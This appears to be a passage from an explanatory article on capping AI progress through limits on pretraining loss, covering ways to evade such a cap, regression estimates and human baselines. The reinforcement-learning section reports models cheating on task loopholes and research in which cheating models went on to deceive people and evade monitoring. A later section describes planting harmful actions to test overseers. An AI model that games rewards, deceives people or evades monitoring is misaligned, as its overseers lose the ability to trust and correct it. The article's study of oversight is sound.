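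Even a crude change to a model might be enough to hide progress. Suppose a model gives 10% of its probability at every step to meaningless tokens that never appear in real text. This lowers the probability of every correct token by a tenth, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. At the 2026 rate, that would hide about eight months of progress. The company could restore the model's original abilities by ignoring the meaningless tokens when people use it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a more extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

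An auditor with access to the model would probably notice either trick. A company that left some useful material out of pretraining and taught it later would be harder to detect, since companies can have legitimate reasons to do that.

Comparing companies' losses is difficult even if they all act honestly. Mowshowitz points out that loss depends on the test text, the tokens and the training data, all of which vary between developers. He would still like every company to publish its figures, because the change between a company's successive models is the most useful information at first. That is enough to track progress, but companies can't share a limit of 0.75 if each measures it differently. An auditor could solve part of the problem by testing every model on the same secret text and calculating loss per character instead of per token. But a company whose models had trained on more text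 of that kind would still get a lower loss.

#### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever earns a reward, including cheating if the task has a loophole. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

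This objection is more worrying than the others because, if it is right, the limit could make AI more dangerous, whereas a limit that misses some progress or that companies evade might just be useless. How much the objection matters depends on how much companies hold back from reinforcement learning now. If they already do as much as they can afford, a limit would change less than Kaplan fears, though they could spend the money they save on pretraining on more reinforcement learning.

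Lorica describes a related problem. Companies could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models, and when the limit loosened, make a larger jump than they would have made without the limit.

#### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would still track loss, but alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He and Pachocki disagree less than the headlines about their exchange suggest. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as limits based on loss "and other measurements", and ifeng (凤凰网) reports that Kaplan thinks the idea of pacing AI has value.

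But their companies describe different goals. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people overall, while Kaplan wants above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Kaplan's measures fit that narrower goal better, because two of them directly concern oversight and AI research. The measure of overall ability would have the same weakness as any composite, but it would capture more than loss does, because it would include what a model learned from reinforcement learning.

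### How much a cap on loss would slow AI

Ivanov tried to estimate how fast models would improve if their loss stopped falling. He used 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each, he measured the loss of the pretrained model it was built from, then fitted a formula of this kind:

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The score is the model's result on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is how much scores rise each year among models with the same loss. Ivanov found that c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores among models with the same loss rose 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

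At their current pace, the best downloadable models would gain 20 points on the index, equal to GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in about a year and a half. If their loss stayed fixed, that gain would take almost three years. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov tested the models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and got much the same estimate each time. This weakens Ord's objection to using code, at least for downloadable models. The larger uncertainty is whether the estimate applies to companies under a cap. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume it does, because a cap would leave reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve, and companies would put much more effort into both. Downloadable models may also learn from the output of stronger private ones, which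 would make their progress a poor guide to what leading companies could do on their own.

OpenAI's history shows that progress at a fixed loss can be much faster. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o3, released in April 2025, have almost identical losses, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. That is about 24 points a year, compared with the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the frontier on its similar scale. A cap at GPT-4o's loss would not have slowed this progress. But much of the gain came from the introduction of reasoning models, and companies may not find another improvement of that size every year.

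#### The case for a limit that only partly works

Halving the pace of AI progress would still be a large effect. If a company needs two years to develop a safeguard and a dangerous ability is one year away, halving the pace would give it enough time. Ivanov thinks it may even be the right amount of slowing. A limit could also start at a level no model has reached, so companies would have time to fix measurement problems before the limit affected anyone.

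Pachocki calls the publication of OpenAI's figures a first step and does not claim that perplexity alone is enough. In *An Alien Mind*, he argues for slowing development where necessary while continuing to work on alignment and monitoring. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers perplexity a natural metric to track and limit in many possible arrangements for pacing AI. Kaplan's objections don't refute this position, because he would also track loss. They are much stronger against a rule that let a company do anything as long as its loss stayed above the minimum.

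A better rule would require safeguards when a model passed any one of several limits. For example, GPT-4.5 might reach the limit on loss first, and o3 the limit on overall ability. Companies would find it harder to evade both limits, and shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would no longer help them avoid the rule. However, it would also cause more false alarms, since each additional measure can be wrong.

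### What a limit relative to people would still need

None of these measures shows how far AI exceeds people. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the intelligence that AI developers produce is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". He added that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. If so, a single limit on how much smarter AI may be than people has the same problem as a single composite score. A model could stay below the limit and still be far better than any specialist at attacking computer networks.

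To connect loss with human ability, researchers could train a series of models to different levels of loss, give them all the same later training, and test each against named groups of specialists. They might find, for example, that models begin to beat professional programmers at a loss of 0.80. But the result would go out of date as later training improved. Ivanov's 6.9 points a year is a rough estimate of how fast this happens. To keep ability constant, the regulator would have to raise the minimum loss every year, banning new models at losses it had previously allowed.

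The human baseline could also rise. Altman and Brockman would let the limits loosen as human abilities grow, but people now do much of their work with AI. Suppose a rule lets AI do up to twice as much research as a team of specialists, and a new model makes the specialists three times as productive. If the regulator measures the specialists while they use the model, the limit also triples, and each better model raises the limit for the next one. To prevent this, a limit on superintelligence would need to use a human baseline from a fixed date, as OpenAI's existing thresholds do, or measure people working without AI.

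A limit on how much "smarter" AI can be than people would also need units. The Epoch Capabilities Index can't be used to measure "twice as smart" because its points are arbitrary. A limit could instead specify a task and a ratio with a clear meaning, such as how long specialists take to find a serious flaw in a program divided by how long the model takes. Each ability would then need its own limit, much like the thresholds that companies already have.

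The most practical comparison in the proposal may be between models and the people who monitor them. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Kaplan wants to track how well models evade monitoring. Evaluators could plant harmful actions in a model's work and count how many the overseers catch with their usual tools. If the overseers caught all of 60 randomly chosen attempts, that would be good evidence that they catch at least 95% of such attempts, because overseers with a lower success rate would catch all 60 less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The model's own attempts might be harder to detect than the planted ones, so evaluators should let a strong model design some of the planted attempts.

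This test's human baseline relates directly to safety, and no one has to decide whether the model is smarter than people overall. Someone outside the company would still need to run it. Pachocki suggests outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards. These organizations would need access to unreleased models, because a limit that applied only at release would not cover the models companies use for their own research.
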